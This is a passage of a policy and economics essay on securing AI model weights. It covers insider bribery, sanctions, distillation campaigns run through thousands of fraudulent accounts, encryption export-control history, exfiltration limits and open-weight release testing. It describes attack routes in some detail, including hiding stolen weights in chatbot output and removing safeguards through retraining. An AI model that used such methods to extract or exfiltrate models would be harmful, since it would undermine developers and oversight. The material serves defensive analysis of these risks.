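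Suppose an engineer would give up $2 million to avoid Ding's punishment and the end of a career. Deterring that engineer from taking a $1 million bribe then requires at least a 50 percent chance of detection. But at the rental prices used earlier, training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A buyer who saves that much can easily offer $5 million, and then even certain detection would not deter the engineer. The next thief may get a much longer sentence, because courts can still impose ten years per count, but the buyer can also raise the offer.

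Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short because buyers abroad are mostly beyond the reach of American courts. In February 2026, it reports, the US began using a 2022 law to impose economic sanctions for the theft of intellectual property. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*), who is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Sanctions can hurt a company that needs foreign banks or suppliers, but they can't recover the stolen files.

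### Distillation

A rival can also get some of a model's abilities without its weights through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is no more than a busy customer might have.

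Later reports gave much larger numbers. The table uses the figures from Anthropic's September report, as given in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
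| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic's first count for Alibaba was far lower, at 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to a letter to two senators described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Either Alibaba's use rose sharply in July or Anthropic had initially missed most of it, so even a company watching its own servers may detect distillation late.

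These figures do not show how much the rivals' models improved. If an exchange averages 1,000 units of text, 151 million exchanges contain 151 billion units, about 1.5 percent of the training data in the earlier example of a 10-trillion-unit run. Answers from a leading model are more useful than ordinary web text, especially in the later stages of training, but a laboratory still needs chips and a good model of its own to make use of them. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that Chinese entities were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

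The American government has mostly responded with warnings. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory in September. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless.

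Legal penalties have been slower to arrive. Distillation breaks the American companies' terms of service, but Osmonbekov found in June that export controls did not cover it (*Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, 2026). By mid-October, the US had not put any company on its export blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation, according to Zhou (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

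Anthropic has had more success by making distillation expensive. At an assumed five cents each, 151 million exchanges cost about $7.5 million, far less than developing a frontier model. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If so, the same amount of data would cost between $75 million and $750 million, and at the upper end a laboratory might do better to produce its own. The safeguards wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests, according to EconoTimes, and some customers had to update their software. Anthropic described these results as early, and distillers will look for ways around the safeguards.

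### Encryption in the 1990s

The US has restricted software exports before, under the encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials opened a criminal investigation of him in 1993, but prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which readers abroad could legally buy, scan and turn back into a working program.

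In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge held that source code was speech, and an appeals court panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single technical review, and anyone could post open source code online after notifying the government.

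The old rules had also lost much of their purpose. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so foreign buyers had plenty of alternatives. The limit on key length had become outdated too. American companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one of these keys in eight days with some 120 computers. A fixed limit on training compute similarly becomes outdated as technology improves.

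Restrictions on weights would share several of these weaknesses. One leak can spread a file worldwide, and one country's export rule doesn't restrict equivalent software from another. The encryption rules also made lawful products less secure, because companies shipped weakened versions abroad. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules had changed, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys and that attackers could exploit them.

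But a competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, while a frontier model takes thousands of chips and hundreds of specialists. Only a few companies can make one, so a government can intervene before there is anything to copy. The constitutional argument against controls may also be weaker. The judges in *Bernstein* relied partly on the fact that people read source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads weights, and a terabyte of them would fill more than 600 million printed pages. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case courts decide that weights are speech.

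Controls on a dangerous model's weights also need stricter compliance than controls on encryption did, because they fail if even one determined user gets the model. Officials in the 1990s could count encryption controls as a partial success because Microsoft and Netscape sold weak encryption to most foreign customers, even though anyone determined could get PGP.

### Paying for security instead of punishment

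Stealing weights takes a single act, and the harm may be permanent. Steven Shavell compared ways of enforcing the law in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) and found that physically preventing an act makes most sense when the threat of punishment can't deter it. To see why this applies to weights, let *k* be the cost of an attempted theft and *q* the chance that it succeeds. If the thief keeps the gain, an attempt pays when

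qg > k + ps.

For a thief whom no court can reach, *ps* is close to zero, however good the investigators are. Better security can still deter theft by raising the cost of an attempt and lowering its chance of success. If the weights are worth $140 million and an attempt costs $5 million, the attempt is profitable whenever the chance of success is above 3.6 percent. If better defenses raise the cost to $28 million, the chance of success must be above 20 percent. A state may value the weights at far more than they cost to train, so defenses against states have to be much stronger.

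Companies will usually spend too little on protecting model weights. Suppose a $150 million program would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5 to 2 percent. A company that would lose $2 billion from a theft saves only $60 million on average, so it won't buy the program. If the theft would do $10 billion of damage to society as a whole, the program saves $300 million and is well worth buying. A security standard would require the company to buy this protection, and governments can enforce it because inspectors can visit the company and courts can fine it. The fine should be for weak security rather than for the theft, because a large penalty for the theft would discourage the company from reporting it.

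One simple defense is to limit how much data can leave the building where a company keeps its weights, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, proposed in 2024. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to remove 1 terabyte of weights. If guards have a 5 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, they will almost certainly notice before the thief finishes. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size cuts the time to 25 days and the guards' chance of noticing to 72 percent. Such a limit suits a model that a company uses only internally. A popular chatbot that gives a billion answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, sends out 2 terabytes of text daily, and a thief could hide a copy of the weights in it.

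Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from bribing employees to breaking into the building. They thought stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Until then, a developer that trains a very dangerous model should assume that at least one government could steal it, which is a reason to secure its systems before training starts.

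Punishment is still useful, although it comes only after the weights have been copied. Insiders live where the police can arrest them, and a company that sells a service built on stolen weights is easier to find than one that uses them privately.

### When the developer publishes the weights

Securing model weights is irrelevant when a developer lets anyone download them. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and only months behind the leading closed ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on November 4. A month later, it led the open models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had already started a debate in Washington about Chinese open models, according to Fedasiuk (2026) in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*.

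Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them, and users can remove its safeguards with a little more training. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can then help only at particular chokepoints. For example, a government could pressure the large cloud companies that host a model, but not everybody who has downloaded it.

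Developers can still make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for the previous model. Filtering therefore canceled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, and anyone can still get a much better hacking tool for free. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which may be why removing explicit material on cyberattacks did not lower the score further.

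Filtering may work better for subjects that depend on specialized facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, though they could use such information if a prompt included it. By the earlier formula, that much retraining takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly an hour on eight H100s. The experiment is good evidence that filtering withstands casual tampering, but a well-funded group could try much harder.

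There is still a strong case for publishing weights. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways a closed service doesn't permit, and hospitals can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Open models also keep prices down and spread control over AI more widely. Customers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lost access overnight in June 2026 because of a government letter. People running downloaded weights can't be cut off that way. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should count only the *marginal risk*, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence in 2024 to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that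 the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

Since publication is irreversible, the time to look for dangers is beforehand. Let *r* be the chance that a model would cause a disaster, *h* the harm, *d* the chance that tests would reveal the danger in time, and *D* the cost of delaying release to run them. If the developer holds back any model that fails, testing is worth the delay when

r > D / (d × h).

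If a three-month delay for testing costs the public $500 million and the tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of a $100 billion disaster is above about 0.6 percent. If 90 percent of that harm would happen anyway because a comparable model is already available to download, the release adds only $10 billion of harm, and the threshold rises to about 6 percent. A developer about to publish the first model with a dangerous new ability should therefore accept a much longer delay than one that is catching up.
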